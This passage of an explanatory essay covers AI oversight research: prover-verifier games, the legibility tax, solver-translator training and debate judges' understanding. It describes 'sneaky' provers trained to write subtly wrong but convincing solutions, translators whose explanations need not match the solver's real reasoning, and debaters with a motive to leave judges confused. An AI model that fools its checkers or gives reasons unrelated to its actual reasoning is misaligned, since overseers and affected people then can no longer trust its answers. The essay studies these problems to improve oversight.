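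Their training method repeats two steps. They first train a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. They then train a much larger model, the prover, to write solutions that convince the verifier. To earn a reward, the prover's solutions must also be correct when it plays a helpful role and wrong when it plays a sneaky one. The next verifier trains on both kinds of solution, so it learns from the tricks that fooled the previous one.

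The sneaky solutions became more subtle over the rounds. One flaw the researchers highlight is translating words into the wrong equations. Suppose a price has risen by 20% to 60 pounds, and the question is what it was before. A sneaky solution might take 20% off 60 and answer 48. The arithmetic is right, but the correct answer is 50, because the rise was 20% of the old price.

People then had up to 45 seconds to check each solution. A prover trained only to get correct answers started to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. The checkers became slower and less accurate. With the prover-verifier game, the checkers judged the helpful solutions as accurately after training as before, even though the prover had become much better at mathematics.

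It would have been better still without the requirement to be legible, and the researchers call the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put it at 60% accuracy against 80%. When they ran a similar comparison with a smaller model, the tax was larger:

| Model | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
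| Trained only to be correct | 57.0% |
| Trained to be correct and checkable at once | 22.3% |
| Trained to be correct, with a second model rewriting its solutions | 56.9% |

The last row shows their remedy, which Kirchner and colleagues had suggested as future work. One model solves the problem as well as it can, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. This removes almost all of the accuracy loss that comes from training a single model to be both correct and easy to check.

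Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check, and they acknowledge that the model in the third row may have done badly partly because it had no room to think before writing its proof. The translator also counts as faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, even if its argument has nothing to do with how the solver found that answer. This hardly matters in school mathematics, where a valid proof is valid wherever it came from, but someone affected by a decision about a loan or a prison sentence would want the actual reasons for it.

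A debate judge has to assess only the decisive claim, while the reader of a legible solution has to follow all of it. Legibility training therefore suits arguments short enough to read, and debate is meant for longer ones. Debate may also reduce accuracy less, since the solver that Kenton and colleagues trained against a critic was nearly as accurate as the one trained with the answer key, though their study used different problems and a different model.

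OpenAI has said its legibility work aims to make answers easy for people and other AI systems to understand and verify, but the experiment with people measured only verification. A reader can confirm each line of a solution and still not see why anyone would have taken those steps. Kirchner and colleagues say that theirs is only one of many possible measures. They note that legible code, for example, might be code that a person can trace step by step, find bugs in, or summarise.

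### How to test for understanding

Those three tasks have close counterparts for a debate. One is to restate a side's case well enough that its supporters accept the statement as theirs. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a strict version in 2011, called the ideological Turing test. A person answers questions as though they held the opposing view, and people who really hold it try to tell these answers from genuine ones. The other tasks are to find the flaw in an argument the judge hasn't seen and to answer a related question.

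The melting ice problem from the physics debates shows how the tests would differ. Suppose a judge has correctly ruled that the water level stays the same when a floating block of ice with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers could then ask about a block with a piece of lead inside. If the ice weighs 920 grams and the lead weighs 57 grams, the floating block displaces 977 cubic centimetres of water. When the ice melts, it becomes 920 cubic centimetres of water, and the lead sinks and takes up only 5. The total is then 925 cubic centimetres, so the level falls.

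A judge who learned only that melting ice does not change the water level will get this wrong. To get it right, they need to know that a floating object displaces its own weight in water and a sunken one displaces its own volume.

For the flaw-finding test, the researchers could show the judge an argument that the lead must raise the water equally in the ice and on the bottom because it weighs the same in both places. For the restatement test, the judge would have to explain why a sensible person might think the level rises when the air escapes. This is harder than it sounds if the judge ruled against that side because its debater dodged a question.

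Somebody can pass the restatement test by picking up the vocabulary of a position without grasping why it holds. The test would also be a poor measure of a language model's understanding as judge, because such models can write a fluent case for almost anything. In most debate experiments the losing debater was only assigned its answer, so there may be no sincere supporter to approve the restatement, and the researchers would have to find people who had made that mistake. All of the tests need a comparison group that hasn't read the debate, since some people will already know about displacement.

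Debate researchers have barely begun to study whether human judges learn more than the verdict. Neither the story experiments nor the studies by Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues were designed to test whether judges could restate a side's case or find the flaw in a new argument. The related question about supersonic flight came closest to testing understanding, but its result was inconclusive.

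### When a correct verdict is enough

How much this omission matters depends on the purpose of the debate. If people use the verdicts only to train a system to solve mathematics problems or write programs, a correct reward is enough, and they can check many of the system's answers by running the program or using the result. Kirchner and colleagues say that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high. That seems right for questions such as whether a bridge will hold, at least if the correct answer settles what to do.

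In other cases people need the reasons as well as the answer. Kirchner and colleagues mention the courts, which publish written opinions so that the public can trust their decisions. A written opinion also lets other judges apply the ruling to new cases and shows the losing side which argument failed, so that it can appeal or change its behaviour. A health official who knows that a mask rule is correct but not why it works can't tell whether it still makes sense outdoors or for a different virus. The lead question tests for this kind of understanding about melting ice.

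Many public decisions also depend on values, and questions of value may have no correct verdict. The main benefit of a debate might then be understanding what the other side cares about. Experiments provide little evidence on this, because measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. Carro and colleagues left out politically polarised topics for this reason and plan to study subjective questions separately.

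A debater trained to win has no reason to teach the judge more than the verdict requires, especially under a word limit. Designers who wanted judges to learn more would have to reward debaters for teaching, for instance by basing part of the reward on how well the judge later answers related questions with known answers. But teaching could conflict with winning whenever the quickest way to win is to leave the judge confused about everything except one point.

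Developers could instead separate answering from explaining, as Kim and Lee did with their solver and translator. They would use debate to train one system to give correct answers, then have another explain those answers to the people affected. Those people would still need to hear an objection to the explanation, because when a lone adviser in the COVID-19 study wrongly contradicted mainstream judges, it persuaded most of them to give up a correct answer.
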